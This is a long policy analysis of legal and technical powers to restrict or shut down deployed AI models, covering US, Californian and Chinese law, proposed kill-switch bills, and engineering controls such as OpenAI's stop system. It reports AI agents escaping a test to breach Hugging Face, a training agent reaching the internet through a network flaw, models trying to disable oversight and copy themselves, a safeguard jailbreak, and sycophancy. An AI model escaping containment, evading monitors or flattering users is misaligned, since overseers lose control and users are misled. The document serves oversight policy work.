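In the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, technology policy specialist Adam Conner argues that the administration's actions together amount to a licensing system, though no single step created a licence. Ten days after signing an order that ruled out mandatory licensing, the administration forced Anthropic to withdraw two models. Two weeks later, OpenAI agreed to hold back GPT-5.6 and gave it only to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with the government. On 8 July, Axios reported that the administration had given OpenAI "the green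 light" for a broad launch. Conner concludes that companies now know what may happen if they refuse.

The administration reportedly finished the framework in early August but did not publish it. Conner (2026) points out in *The Many Open Questions* that this leaves unclear which models the framework covers, who has seen it, and whether companies may still share their models with other governments.

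Conner is right that a government request puts more pressure on a company after the government has punished another one. But "licensing" is a slightly misleading word for this, because a real licensing law would give companies published criteria and usually a way to appeal. Just Security argues that the administration would also have needed authority from a statute to create a mandatory system lawfully.

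None of this lets the government order the company to act on the Saturday of the hospital attacks, because the framework covers the weeks before release and the model is already in public use. At best, officials would be familiar with the model from their own tests and know whom to call at the company.

### State laws on frontier models

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to developers of models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million have the most duties. They must publish a framework that explains how they manage catastrophic risks, follow it, and report on those risks when they release a new model. The law's full text, reproduced in AGORA's database of AI laws as *California SB 53* (2025), gives the state no power to restrict or shut down a model. It mentions injunctions only to protect whistleblowers from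 retaliation.

Developers must report a critical safety incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours. But the hospital attacks might not count, even if a patient died, because the law's definition of catastrophic risk covers cyberattacks that a model carries out without meaningful human oversight. If criminals direct the attacks and only use the model for help, the provider could say it has nothing to report.

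California's SB 53 could put some indirect pressure on a provider. If the provider's published framework promised to withdraw a misused model and it failed to do so, the state attorney general could sue. The penalty is at most $1 million per violation, which a large provider could easily afford. In November 2026, an expert panel convened by California's governor recommended giving state officials a shutdown power, according to the Lost Coast Outpost's *Newsom Touts an AI Kill Switch to Halt Dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic Releases* (2026). The legislature has not yet acted on the recommendation.

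New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. It requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, with fines of up to $1 million for a first violation (*New York RAISE Act*, The Paypers, November 2026). Illinois's SB 315 also takes effect at the start of 2027. *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (Morrison Foerster, July 2026) calls it the first state law to require annual independent audits of large developers, beginning in 2028.

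These publishing, reporting and auditing duties might reveal a problem sooner, and an auditor's report could be valuable evidence in court. But a state that wanted to take a model offline would still need an injunction under some other law.

### China's powers to suspend a service

China's interim measures on generative AI services offered to the public, in force since August 2023, require a provider that discovers a user breaking the law to warn the user, limit what they can do, or suspend or end their service. The provider must also keep records and report the matter to the authorities.

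A provider that declined to act on the hospital attacks would therefore already be breaking the rules. Regulators can order it to correct the problem and, if it refuses or the case is serious, to suspend the service. Other laws, including the Cybersecurity Law, let them close websites and revoke business licences for certain violations. Providers of chatbots and similar public services generally have to register with the authorities before launch, so officials know whom to contact.

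The measures also let the national internet regulator have other organisations take technical steps against a service offered from abroad that breaks Chinese rules, which in practice can mean blocking it. Blocking it would keep people in China from using the American model but would not affect attackers elsewhere.

China thus has the clearest power to suspend a deployed service, but weaker protection against misuse of that power. Companies can ask for an official review or go to court, but Chinese courts answer to the Communist Party and are unlikely to overrule it on security. The same rules require AI services to uphold "core socialist values", so regulators can suspend a chatbot for its political answers as well as for helping hackers.

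The measures apply to services offered to the public in mainland China, and many leading Chinese developers also publish their models' weights. Regulators could suspend a developer's own chatbot within hours, but anyone who had downloaded the weights could keep using the model to attack the hospitals.

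## Proposed shutdown powers in Congress and California

In 2024, California's legislature passed a bill requiring AI developers to build a way to shut down their models, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. By November 2026, Newsom was backing a stronger measure that would let state officials order a shutdown, and members of Congress had proposed similar powers for the federal government. None of these proposals had become law by early December.

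### SB 1047 and its veto

The California Legislature's *SB 1047* mainly covered models that took more than 10^26 computing operations and more than $100 million to train. Before training one, a developer would have had to be able to carry out a "full shutdown" promptly. A full shutdown meant stopping the training and every copy or modified version that the developer controlled. A developer that published its weights would not have had to stop copies that other people had downloaded.

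Developers also had to set out in advance when they would shut a model down, and to consider whether a shutdown might disrupt critical infrastructure. Companies that rented out large computing clusters had to be able to cut off a customer's training or inference.

The bill would have made sure that a shutdown was technically possible, but it gave no official the power to order one. It left that decision to the company or a court. The bill prohibited developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of causing or enabling "critical harm", such as a cyberattack on infrastructure that killed many people or did at least $500 million of damage. If a developer's violation put public safety at imminent risk, the attorney general could sue and ask a judge for an injunction.

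Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. His main objection, according to eWeek's *California Needs AI Law to Protect from 'Irreversible Harms'*, was that it covered all large models regardless of risk, rather than high-risk models of every size. The R Street Institute's *California's AI Contradiction* quotes his complaint that it applied "stringent standards to even the most basic functions". The bill would have covered a large model that mostly wrote advertising copy but not a small one that was very good at hacking.

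California's next attempt, SB 53, was milder. According to a California Assembly analysis, one set of amendments required developers only to disclose whether they could shut down a model under their control. Unlike SB 1047, these amendments did not require developers to be able to do so.

### The Hugging Face breach

Hugging Face disclosed on 16 July 2026 that someone had broken into its systems, and OpenAI announced on 21 July that its models were responsible. PYMNTS's *House Bill Seeks DHS Authority to Throttle Rogue AI Systems* identifies the models as GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable one that OpenAI had not yet released. OpenAI was testing their hacking abilities at the time. The company called the incident "unprecedented", according to Politico's *House AI ‘kill switch’ bill unveiled as OpenAI hack raises alarms* (2026).

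On 23 July, Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act in the House of Representatives. They cited the breach as a reason for the bill but had not written it in response. Virtualization & Cloud Review's *Just Before Hugging Face Breach, AI Kill Switch Bill Was Introduced* (2026) notes that the draft is dated 13 July, before either company had said anything publicly.

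The sponsors also had the June order in mind. *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026) says the Commerce Department had to "awkwardly use an export law" to stop Anthropic's models. It also says the bill addresses the problems caused by both incidents, but the bill's text only partly supports that claim.

### Who the AI Kill Switch Act would cover

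The *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), a bill in the U.S. House of Representatives, would let the secretary of homeland security, acting through the director of CISA, order a large AI provider to restrict or shut down a model. CISA's emergency directives currently bind only other parts of the government. Representative Lieu's office has published the draft of 13 July. The House recorded the bill as H.R. 9917 on 23 July, so some details of the introduced version may differ from that draft.

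The draft covers AI systems developed with more than $100 million worth of computing power, at current American cloud prices. It applies to a company that runs such a system, or a product that incorporates one, and offers it to others through an API, a hosted service or something similar. The company is covered only if it and its affiliates earned at least $500 million from the technology in the previous calendar year. Personal, academic and other non-commercial uses are exempt.

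Besides the developer, these conditions could cover a cloud host that runs a provider's model on its own servers, as AWS does with Claude on Bedrock, if the host earned enough from covered models. They could also cover a very large deployer. This would help when a model runs on several companies' machines, because the department could send an order to each company that qualified.

The revenue test is less clear for a new model. If "such technology" means covered models in general, Anthropic's sales of older Claude models would count towards the $500 million. If it means the particular model, a model launched in June would have no revenue from the previous year, and the department could not order its provider to do anything until the following January at the earliest. The sponsors presumably intend the first reading, since they mention Fable 5, but a provider resisting an order would have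 an incentive to argue for the second.

The department would have to update both definitions within 90 days of the bill becoming law and every year after that. It would have to consider the burden on small businesses, what the technology can do, how companies release the weights, and the need to cover work that could advance hacking or the development of chemical, biological or nuclear weapons.

### What companies would have to be able to do

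Under the draft, the department would require each covered company to be able to stop inference, cut off users' access, and shut the model down. Companies would also need a way to suspend particular accounts or patterns of use that they or the department had identified as risky. The draft lists stopping inference and shutting down separately but defines neither, which leaves unclear whether shutting down also means ending training or cutting off copies at a cloud host.

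The department would also have to consider requiring milder measures, including slowing the model down, giving it less computing power, disabling one of its capabilities, and moving the work that depends on it to a backup or an earlier version. The draft calls this a "graduated deployment-corrections framework", which closely matches the approach of O'Brien and colleagues. The draft largely leaves the design of these controls to the department's rules and to voluntary standards that the department would publish within 180 days.

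Companies would have 15 days to report a serious incident after becoming aware of it. This is a strange deadline for an emergency law, because the department can issue an order only after deciding that an incident has happened, and the company is likely to know first.

### The four kinds of covered incident

An order would require a "covered incident", and the draft lists four kinds. These include interference with a lawful instruction to shut a model down, and cases where a model does something its developer or operator did not intend and causes at least ten deaths or $100 million of economic damage. They also include cases where a model hides an ability, intention or action from a system meant to monitor it or shut it down.

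The fourth kind is a "loss-of-control scenario", in which a model pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend. The draft's examples include a model that disobeys instructions in a high-stakes setting, changes its own safety restrictions, or gains unauthorised access to its own weights.

The harm trigger is demanding, but the loss-of-control trigger could be very easy to meet. Suppose a company tells an AI agent to tidy a database, and the agent decides to delete old records the company wanted to keep. Under a literal reading of the trigger, the agent has pursued an unintended goal, although nobody is in danger. The requirement that an order be "proportionate" should prevent the department from shutting down a popular model over a mistake like this. But officials could still use a minor incident as grounds for a milder order, or argue that it was a sign of something worse.

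### From the order to the appeals court

The secretary would have to consult the commerce secretary and the director of national intelligence before deciding that an incident had occurred. The order could then require any action "proportionate to the nature and immediacy" of the incident. The draft requires the department to consider the risk of disrupting critical infrastructure when it writes its general rules, but not explicitly when it issues individual orders. Officials could therefore argue that a shutdown was proportionate to a dangerous incident without first finding out which hospitals used the model.

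As soon as practicable, the company would also have to notify users as far as it could, preserve the weights and the technical records of the model's activity so that investigators could find out what had gone wrong, and confirm to the department that it had obeyed. The department would then have to verify this, for instance through an inspection.

A company that objected would have 48 hours to ask the secretary to reconsider, and would have to obey in the meantime. The department would then have five days to answer, and silence would count as a refusal. If the order arrived at 6pm on a Friday and the company took the full 48 hours, the department could wait until 6pm the next Friday to reply, so a mistaken shutdown could last a week before anyone had to reconsider it.

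The company would also have 60 days to ask the federal appeals court in Washington to review the order. The draft does not specify whether the court could suspend the order during its review, though federal appeals courts ordinarily can.

The draft sets no end date for an order and no conditions for bringing a model back. Lutnick's letter to Anthropic also omitted both. By contrast, Australian authorisations and Indian internet suspensions expire within weeks unless officials issue new ones. The draft would require the secretary to report each order to Congress but sets no deadline for doing so.

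A company that defied an order would face a civil penalty of up to $20 million a day. Other violations, such as failing to maintain the required controls, would cost up to $2 million a day. The larger fine could far exceed the daily revenue of a company that only just met the revenue test of $500 million a year, or about $1.4 million a day. A provider with annual revenue of $20 billion takes in about $55 million a day, so it could pay the fine and keep the model running.

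The department would also have to give the company notice and a chance to be heard before imposing a fine. In an urgent case, it would probably do better to ask the attorney general to seek a court order, which the draft allows. That would bring in a judge quickly, as a public nuisance suit would today, but the government would have a much clearer legal claim.

### California's report and executive order

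Newsom signed executive order N-9-26 in September 2026, after a summer in which AI agents attacked outside computer systems. As Kuang reported in *Newsom orders new AI safety rules for state agencies* (2026), the order revived the "kill switch" from the bill he had vetoed two years earlier. It also led to a panel of four experts, including Alondra Nelson, a former White House science adviser, and Gillian Hadfield, an AI and law scholar at Johns Hopkins University. California's Government Operations Agency consulted the panel and the state's emergency services office, and published its report, *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*, on 18 November.

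The report recommends letting the state order a shutdown when a model poses an imminent threat. The order would take effect immediately, and a court would review it afterwards. According to the Lost Coast Outpost, the power would apply when a company refused to contain a system that had gone wrong. Australia's law has a similar condition for its action directions.

Making refusal a condition protects a company that is already fixing the problem, but officials and the company may disagree about what counts as refusal. The White House could have called Dario Amodei's 12 June request for more time a refusal, while Anthropic could have called it a reasonable answer to a vague demand. A statute could prevent much of this disagreement by requiring officials to state the threat and set a deadline, after which inaction would count as refusal.

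The report also recommends that developers prepare a layered "risk containment protocol" for shutting down their models, and that state-licensed auditors test it. The federal draft requires companies to have the means to shut down, but has no comparable requirement for an independent test before an emergency. California's approach would give the state a better chance of finding a broken control before it was needed.

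The value of such a test depends on the auditor's independence. Rif Saurous of the auditing organisation METR told a California Senate hearing in October that auditors are under "soft pressure" to stay on good terms with AI companies. The report suggests that state officials consider assigning auditors themselves. Under its proposals, the state could also revoke the licence of an auditor that was not independent or competent enough.

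Developers would have to report critical safety incidents within 48 hours instead of the current 15 days. *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) also describes a power to limit the use of AI systems to design their successors. That power concerns development, so it would do little about a dangerous model already in public use.

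A recommendation has no legal force, and Newsom is about to leave office. Legislators can introduce new bills when they return to Sacramento on 7 December, and Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has promised to work with them to put "real shutdown authority into law". Anthropic said it was encouraged by the report's contribution to the debate on matters such as independent evaluation, but this does not amount to endorsing the shutdown power.

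### The SAFE AI Act and Anthropic's own proposal

The day after California published its report, Representatives Sara Jacobs (D), Don Beyer (D) and Celeste Maloy (R) released an outline of a broader federal bill, the Safe and Accountable Federal Evaluations of Artificial Intelligence Act. The Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026) describes requirements for safety frameworks, incident reports and outside checks, with civil penalties for violations. The bill would also create a "targeted emergency authority" to stop models that pose a "serious and immediate danger".

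That trigger is based on danger, so it could apply before an incident, unlike the one in the AI Kill Switch Act. Jacobs's office promises due process but does not say who would issue an order or how a company could appeal. The sponsors were still asking experts for advice on the text in November. They described the bill as a floor that would let states adopt stronger rules, which would allow California's shutdown power.

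Tech Times UK's *Anthropic's AI Bill* (2026) reports that Anthropic gave American lawmakers a draft bill that would limit government action against advanced models to imminent, catastrophic risks, such as cyberattacks or biological weapons. Critics called the draft autocratic and accused technology companies of deciding how many deaths were acceptable; the figure at issue was apparently 50.

Anthropic has an interest in a narrow power because it was the target of a broad one. But the critics' complaint depends on whether the draft requires 50 people to be at risk or to have been harmed. If a risk to 50 people is enough, the government could act before anyone was hurt, and in that respect Anthropic's trigger would be more protective than the harm trigger in Lieu and Moran's bill, which applies only after ten people have died or $100 million of damage has been done.

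Congress has little time left to act on any of these ideas in 2026. Bills lapse if they have not become law when the current Congress ends in early January, and their sponsors then have to reintroduce them. Democrats take over the majority that month, and Chamber of Progress, a technology policy coalition, has called on the new Congress to set AI safety standards (Dille, 2026, *Tech policy coalition calls for new Congress to set AI safety standards*).

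### Does the federal bill cover the Hugging Face breach?

The AI Kill Switch Act excludes anything that happens during "red-teaming or other structured testing". Red-teaming means attacking a system, or provoking it to misbehave, to find its weaknesses. The exclusion makes sense in general, because companies would be reluctant to look for dangerous behaviour if finding it could lead to a shutdown. But it might also cover incidents like the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's models, which happened while OpenAI was testing their hacking abilities.

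The government could argue that the exclusion stopped applying when the agents escaped. The draft defines red-teaming as testing in a controlled environment, and Hugging Face's servers were not part of OpenAI's test. OpenAI could reply that the exclusion also covers "other structured testing", which the draft does not define, and that the attack resulted from a test even though it ended up elsewhere. The government's reading is more sensible, given that the sponsors cite this breach, but a judge would have to choose between the two readings after the order had been issued.

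OpenAI might also argue that the draft does not cover the unreleased model. The draft covers companies that make "such technology" available to others, and OpenAI had not yet offered that model to customers. Congress could easily fix both problems by stating that testing loses its exemption as soon as a model affects a system whose owner has not agreed to take part, and that the law covers models used internally.

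Even a perfectly worded power might not have stopped the attack much sooner, because the department would not have known which company to order until OpenAI identified the agents as its own. California's 48-hour reporting rule might not have helped either, if the 48 hours began only when the company discovered the incident. OpenAI also had little reason to refuse to stop the attack once it had traced it.

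### Can the government act before any harm is done?

The secretary may issue an order only after finding that a covered incident "has occurred". If a model in public use hides one of its abilities from a monitoring system, that counts as a covered incident, so the department can act before the model uses that ability to do any damage.

Tests are one of the most likely ways to discover that a model conceals things or resists shutdown, but the draft bill does not count what happens in them as covered incidents. Hamza Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute, a group that campaigns on AI risk, supports the bill by citing controlled tests in which advanced models tried to disable their own oversight and copy themselves elsewhere. Those results are good evidence of danger, but the bill would not cover them. If a company had already released the model, officials would have to wait for it to do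 something similar outside a test.

The draft's graduated framework does allow for preventive action. It would apply when there was evidence of a "credible risk" of an incident, so the department might write rules requiring companies to prepare at that stage to restrict a model. But the secretary could issue orders only after an incident had occurred. Adding "or is imminent" to the clause granting that power would solve the problem, though it would also let officials act on a prediction that could be wrong.

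In the hospital attacks described earlier, the department could argue that the provider never intended its model to attack hospitals, but it would also have to show that the model had caused at least ten deaths or $100 million in damage. California's proposed power fits this case far better, because the threat is imminent and the company has refused to deal with it.

### Would the June safeguard bypass qualify?

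The jailbreak that led to the order against Anthropic would probably not have been a covered incident, despite what the sponsors say. Nobody reported deaths or $100 million in damage. As far as is publicly known, the model did not resist shutdown or hide anything. It was following its users' instructions when it found and exploited flaws in code. Amazon's findings also came from researchers examining the model, so Anthropic could have argued that the findings came from structured testing.

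The draft's definition of loss of control requires the model to pursue a goal of its own that the developer or operator did not intend. That does not cover a user tricking a model into helping, although the government might have called the bypass a loss of control because the model did something Anthropic's safeguards were meant to prevent. If Congress wants the bill to replace the export-control letter, it needs to add a trigger for serious safeguard failures, with some test of how much extra harm a failure makes possible. Anthropic's comparison with eight other models would be relevant evidence for that test.

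The bypass could have qualified under California's recommendation if officials had shown that it created an imminent threat. The White House and Anthropic disagreed about whether it did, and state officials might have had to decide without seeing the National Security Agency's assessment. The order would have taken effect before a court could hear Anthropic's side. Under the SAFE AI Act, the parties would have had much the same argument over "serious and immediate danger".

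Frazier (2026), in *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?*, argues that such proposals leave it unclear who would order a shutdown, what they could shut off and when a shutdown would be justified. The AI Kill Switch Act does specify who would decide, but the other two criticisms are fair. Bureau of AI's *Emergency AI Powers Need Clear, Testable Triggers* makes a similar criticism of the November proposals. Words such as "imminent" can cover dangers that legislators did not foresee, but a law can still specify what evidence officials need, such as a reproducible attack or signs that criminals are already using it.

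### Capable models below the threshold

The $100 million threshold in the federal draft has the same problem that Newsom saw in SB 1047. Training cost is a rough guide to danger, and it becomes less reliable as developers learn to train capable models more cheaply. It is still a convenient test because a developer can estimate it before anyone knows what the model can do.

Falling computing prices make this worse. If renting one chip costs $2.50 an hour, $100 million buys 40 million hours, enough to run 10,000 chips for about five and a half months. If the price falls to $1.25, a developer can use twice as much computing power and stay below the threshold. The draft refers to the "prevailing" price but does not specify a date. If that means the price when the department issues an order, a model that cost $150 million to train would no longer be covered once prices had fallen by a third, even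 though it would be just as dangerous.

Distillation, which trains a model on the outputs of a stronger one, creates another gap because it can produce a capable model with relatively little computing power. The draft counts the computing power used to "develop" a system but does not specify whether this includes what another company used to develop the stronger model.

The revenue test leaves out a new company with a dangerous model and few customers. It would also exclude many developers that give their weights away, although a large cloud host that sold access to the same model might still be covered. California's legislature anticipated part of this problem. It acknowledged in SB 53, as reproduced by AGORA, that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may one day pose significant catastrophic risks and require further legislation.

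When it updates the rules, the Department of Homeland Security could lower the thresholds or define covered technology by what a model can do. A definition based on capability would address Newsom's objection, and the voluntary federal framework already uses tests of hacking ability to decide which models qualify. But somebody has to test a model before such a definition can apply to it, and a small developer may never submit its model for testing. A law could combine the two approaches by requiring only developers above a certain size to build and test shutdown controls in advance, because these cost money, while applying the emergency power to providers of any size whose deployed models met the trigger. Small providers might need more time or help to comply.

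| Proposal | Trigger | Who decides | Speed | Review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047 (vetoed in 2024) | Violation that harms people or property or puts public safety at imminent risk | A judge, if the attorney general sues | Depends on the court; developers had to be able to shut down promptly | Ordinary court appeal |
| AI Kill Switch Act (draft of 13 July 2026) | Covered incident that has occurred outside structured testing | Secretary of homeland security, through CISA's director, after consulting two other officials | Set in the order; company must confirm compliance as soon as practicable | Petition within 48 hours, answer within five days; appeals court if the company files within 60 days; a petition to the secretary does not suspend the order |
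| *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond* (recommendation to California) | Imminent threat that the company refuses to contain | State officials | Immediate | Court review while the order is in force |
| SAFE AI Act (as announced in November 2026) | Serious and immediate danger | Federal government; official not named in the announcement | Not specified in the announcement | Due process promised without details |

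## Restriction, rollback and shutdown as technical capabilities

The AI Kill Switch Act and California's expert report would both require providers to build controls over their models, but leave most of the engineering to later rules or the companies. A provider that receives an order needs a control that fits the danger and disrupts as few other people as possible. It also needs to know what will keep running after using it.

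In 2023, O'Brien and colleagues sorted deployment corrections into five groups: limits by user, limits by frequency, limits by capability, limits by use, and shutdown. Rollback is not a separate group and appears mainly as a fallback for customers who lose a newer model. They expect providers to combine measures, for example by letting only outside auditors fine-tune a model (train it further for a particular task) while everyone else can still use it.

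### Limits by user and by frequency

A provider can restrict users with a blocklist, which shuts out named accounts, groups or internet addresses, or with an allowlist, which admits only people the provider has approved.

A blocklist suits a danger from a few people the provider can identify, such as the gang behind the hospital attacks. It has very little effect on ordinary users, unless they share an internet address with an attacker. But an attacker can open a new account, steal one, or reach the model through a deployer's product.

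An allowlist, which limits access to approved users, is useful when the provider cannot identify the people who pose the danger. It is much harsher than blocking particular users, because small companies and independent researchers lose access if nobody thought to include them. It can also fail if an attacker takes over an approved account.

Frequency limits cap how much anyone can do in a given time. O'Brien and colleagues list caps on the number of prompts, calls the model makes to other software, users, and applications built on the model. These caps suit dangers that depend on volume, such as mass phishing or disinformation.

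In one hypothetical scenario, a company raises its hourly limit on prompts, which makes AI agents practical for the first time. Journalists then discover that agents built on the model are running a campaign to destabilise a small country. The company restores the old limit for everyone except approved safety-critical customers, and needs several months to identify the attackers and add other protections before it can raise the limit again.

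A cap on requests hurts the heaviest legitimate users most, and a determined attacker can evade it by spreading work over many accounts. Under Anthropic's published limits, for instance, someone with 100 first-tier accounts could send more requests than a fourth-tier customer. A cap is also nearly useless when a single answer could do the damage, such as a design for a dangerous virus.

### Limits by capability and by use

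A capability restriction takes away or weakens something the model can do. The provider can filter out answers that look like malware or viral genomes, switch off fine-tuning, or retrain the model to remove an ability. It can also shorten the context window, the amount of text the model can consider at once, though this would hamper everyone who works with long documents.

Filtering works best against dangers with a recognisable form. Before restoring Fable 5, Anthropic added a classifier of this kind, which caused more false alarms for programmers. An attacker may get past a filter by splitting a harmful task into parts that look innocent. O'Brien and colleagues note that a common retraining method, which trains a model on human ratings of its answers, steers it away from dangerous outputs without removing the underlying ability. A new jailbreak could make that ability usable again.

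Under a use restriction, the provider forbids using the model for a particular purpose. If a model turned out to make mistakes with drug doses, the provider could ban that use without affecting other users. Hospitals would bear the whole burden, though, and might have no alternative ready. Such bans are also hard to enforce, because the provider sees the text of a request but often not what the deployer does with the answer. The provider can enforce a ban more reliably by cutting off the model's access to certain tools or by offering a narrower version trained for one job.

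### Shutdown

Shutdown suits a danger that the provider cannot confine to particular users, abilities or purposes, such as a model that deceives its operators or a failed safeguard that nobody can repair quickly. O'Brien and colleagues' shutdown options include withdrawing the model from the market, cutting power to the machines that host it, destroying the model, and banning its return until an independent review approves it.

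These measures differ in how easily the provider can reverse them. A provider can restore a withdrawn model within hours. Destroying the weights would prevent that but also deprive investigators of evidence. A shutdown cuts off every user, but the danger can continue if a copy of the model exists outside the provider's control.

### Agents that work for hours

The 2023 scheme needs some updating for agents. It already includes caps on a model's calls to other software and limits on its freedom to set itself new sub-goals. But many of the scheme's measures count prompts or filter individual answers, and a single prompt can now start hours of work by many agents. OpenAI once assigned 10,000 agents to the Navier–Stokes problem in mathematics, according to the Japanese news report *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (日本時事新聞, 2026). A cap on prompts would barely slow a job like that, so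 the provider would have to cap the number of agents working at once, their running time or the actions they take.

Filters have a similar problem, because each step in an agent's work may look ordinary. Programmers read settings files, copy passwords and connect to servers every day, but together these steps can amount to a break-in.

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes failures that appeared when staff began limited use of a model trained for long tasks. The company's tests before deployment had not caught them. OpenAI paused access, built new tests, started monitoring whole sequences of actions, and gave users more visibility and control before restoring limited access.

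OpenAI reports that the new monitor can pause a session and ask the user whether to continue. If the alarm is false, an honest user loses a few minutes and the agent keeps its progress. A pause does little to stop a criminal, who will approve the next step, so the provider also needs to be able to end a job without asking the customer.

Stopping an AI agent mid-task can itself cause damage. An agent moving a company's customer records to a new database might leave half of them in each place. Providers can reduce this risk by designing agents to save their work at safe stopping points, but an agent attacking a hospital has to stop immediately, even if it hasn't reached one.

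AI agents have already interfered with systems meant to monitor them, so none of these controls should depend on the model's cooperation.

### Keys, traffic, jobs and credentials

Suppose the travel company with the Claude assistant also uses an agent to rebook passengers when an airline cancels a flight. The agent has a key for sending requests to the model, a token for accessing the airline's booking system, and permission to charge the company's card.

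If only one agent is misbehaving, the provider can revoke its key and refuse its next request. This also stops any other software that uses the same key, so a company will face less disruption if it gives each agent a separate key. Cutting off access quickly can also mean losing information. O'Brien and colleagues point out that security staff sometimes leave an attacker connected for a while to learn who it is and how to keep it out, which they can't do once they have cut it off.

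If the whole model is dangerous, the provider has to stop routing requests to it. Its gateway can return an error for any request that names the model, or send the request to a different model. The provider then has to stop the dangerous model on every group of machines that runs it, because employees or test systems may reach some of them without going through the gateway.

An agent is usually a program that repeatedly sends requests to a model and carries out the actions the model chooses. If the program runs on the provider's machines, the provider can end it. If it runs on a customer's machines, such as a travel company's, shutting down the model prevents the agent from choosing new actions, although the program may keep sending requests. Scripts the agent has already started may also keep running, so one that cancels bookings could continue all night.

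The token for the booking system is harder to deal with. The provider can delete any copy it holds, but the agent may have saved another elsewhere, and only the airline or the travel company can cancel the token itself. Some systems also accept a token until it expires, even if someone has withdrawn the permission behind it. The provider therefore needs a record of the outside services each job has connected to, so it can warn their owners at once.

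### OpenAI's 35-second stop

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November 2026, describes how the company guards against dangerous behaviour by its models from training to public release. OpenAI tightened these protections after its agents broke into Hugging Face. One protection is a central system that tracks research jobs and can stop them. OpenAI's *Control Room*, a separate account of that system, states that the system halts a model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to stop or pause a job.

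凤凰网's *OpenAI部署“Control Room”控制系统* (2026), a Chinese news report, describes how Control Room stops a job. When a monitor finds a job that has to stop, it sends the job's ID to Control Room. The next time the job requests output from the model, the software that runs the model checks whether the job still has permission and refuses if it does not. The refusal can be delayed because the software stores recent permissions for a short time to avoid checking every request afresh. OpenAI is trying to reduce this delay to zero.

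日本時事新聞 notes that the check works even if a researcher forgot to build a stop function into a program, because it happens where the model runs. It also works without the agent's cooperation, since an agent cannot take another step without output from the model.

The 35-second figure covers OpenAI's research systems: training, testing, data processing and the agents that researchers run. It does not cover ChatGPT or the API that deployers use. According to 凤凰网, OpenAI describes its public services as more centralised, with their own means of taking a model down, but it has not said how quickly those means work.

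The figure also leaves out the time it takes to notice a problem and decide what to do, which can be far longer. On 20 September 2026, an OpenAI agent in training exploited a flaw in the network settings to send a question to an outside chatbot. A monitor detected this within 15 minutes and a person began to investigate three minutes later, but 日本時事新聞 reports that OpenAI took two and a half hours to stop the job. An instant stop button would have saved almost none of that time.

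OpenAI now stops a research job automatically if a monitor detects that the model has reached the internet. Automation makes sense there because a false alarm only delays an experiment. A provider would have to be more cautious about letting a monitor switch off a model that hospitals were using.

If the stop system, Control Room, fails or somebody tampers with it, the research jobs it covers receive no output until it is working again. Engineers call this failing closed. It prevents an agent from escaping control by disabling the system, but in a public service it would turn every fault in the control system into an outage for customers.

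On 9 July 2025, OpenAI caused an outage by installing faulty code in a control system, on a group of machines that mainly managed low-priority work but also managed some models in public use. OpenAI's *High error rates in gpt-4.1-mini API and ChatGPT Search* (2025) records that one model's API was less reliable for about 20 minutes and ChatGPT's search for about 35. A public stop system could have a backup that takes over after a fault, but the provider would then have two systems to protect from attackers.

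### Telling users apart

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry group founded by OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft, lists several ways to control access to a model, including verifying users, giving them different levels of access, and releasing the model in stages. All of these depend on what the provider knows about its users. Anthropic could not follow the June 2026 order literally because it did not know its users' nationalities.

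| Restriction | Data the provider needs | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Block one customer | Account, payment and contact details | The customer can open or steal another account |
| Block a country | Internet and billing addresses | Users can disguise their location |
| Block a nationality | Proof of citizenship for every user | Checks are intrusive, and deployers' users are hard to reach |
| Keep hospitals connected | A verified list of hospitals and their accounts | Some hospitals use the model through another company |
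| Reserve an ability for experts | Proof of employer, profession and purpose | An approved person may misuse it or lose a password |

Paying customers are the easiest to identify. O'Brien and colleagues warn that the users of deployers' products are harder to identify, and that restricting them may require deployers to check their own customers and share data with the provider. A deployer could assign each customer a random number and attach it to their requests, so that the provider could block a customer without learning who it was. This would work against a criminal customer, but a criminal who ran the deployer could invent new numbers at will.

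To restrict a model by nationality, the deployer would have to check passports and mark each request as permitted or not. Ordinary users would have to hand over documents to ask a chatbot a question, and the collected passport data could be stolen. Officials can avoid much of this by basing an order on information that providers already hold, such as the account, the organisation or the type of request.

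Providers have started to collect better information about some users. OpenAI offers stronger abilities to approved security specialists through its Daybreak programme and to life scientists through its Rosalind programme. In a crisis, its lists of these users would let it withdraw the abilities from the public but leave them with the specialists, who might need them to repair the damage. OpenAI also looks for past misuse by combining evidence from several accounts, which makes it harder for an attacker to evade a block by opening new accounts.

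### The GPT-4o rollback

OpenAI carried out the best-documented rollback of a widely used model in April 2025, after an update made GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, noticeably sycophantic. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

OpenAI began releasing the update on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that automated tests had looked good and that a small trial group had seemed to like the new version. Some expert testers felt that its behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI released it anyway, and by Sunday the sycophancy was clear.

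Late that night, OpenAI changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that a model receives before each conversation. This quickly reduced the harm without replacing the model, but it was only a partial remedy, and a provider could not rely on it if a model did not follow its instructions.

OpenAI's full rollback of a ChatGPT model update began on Monday and took about 24 hours. OpenAI says it took that long to keep the service stable and avoid new faults. Free users got the earlier version back first, and paying users got it later on Tuesday, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT model update after complaints about tone* (2025).

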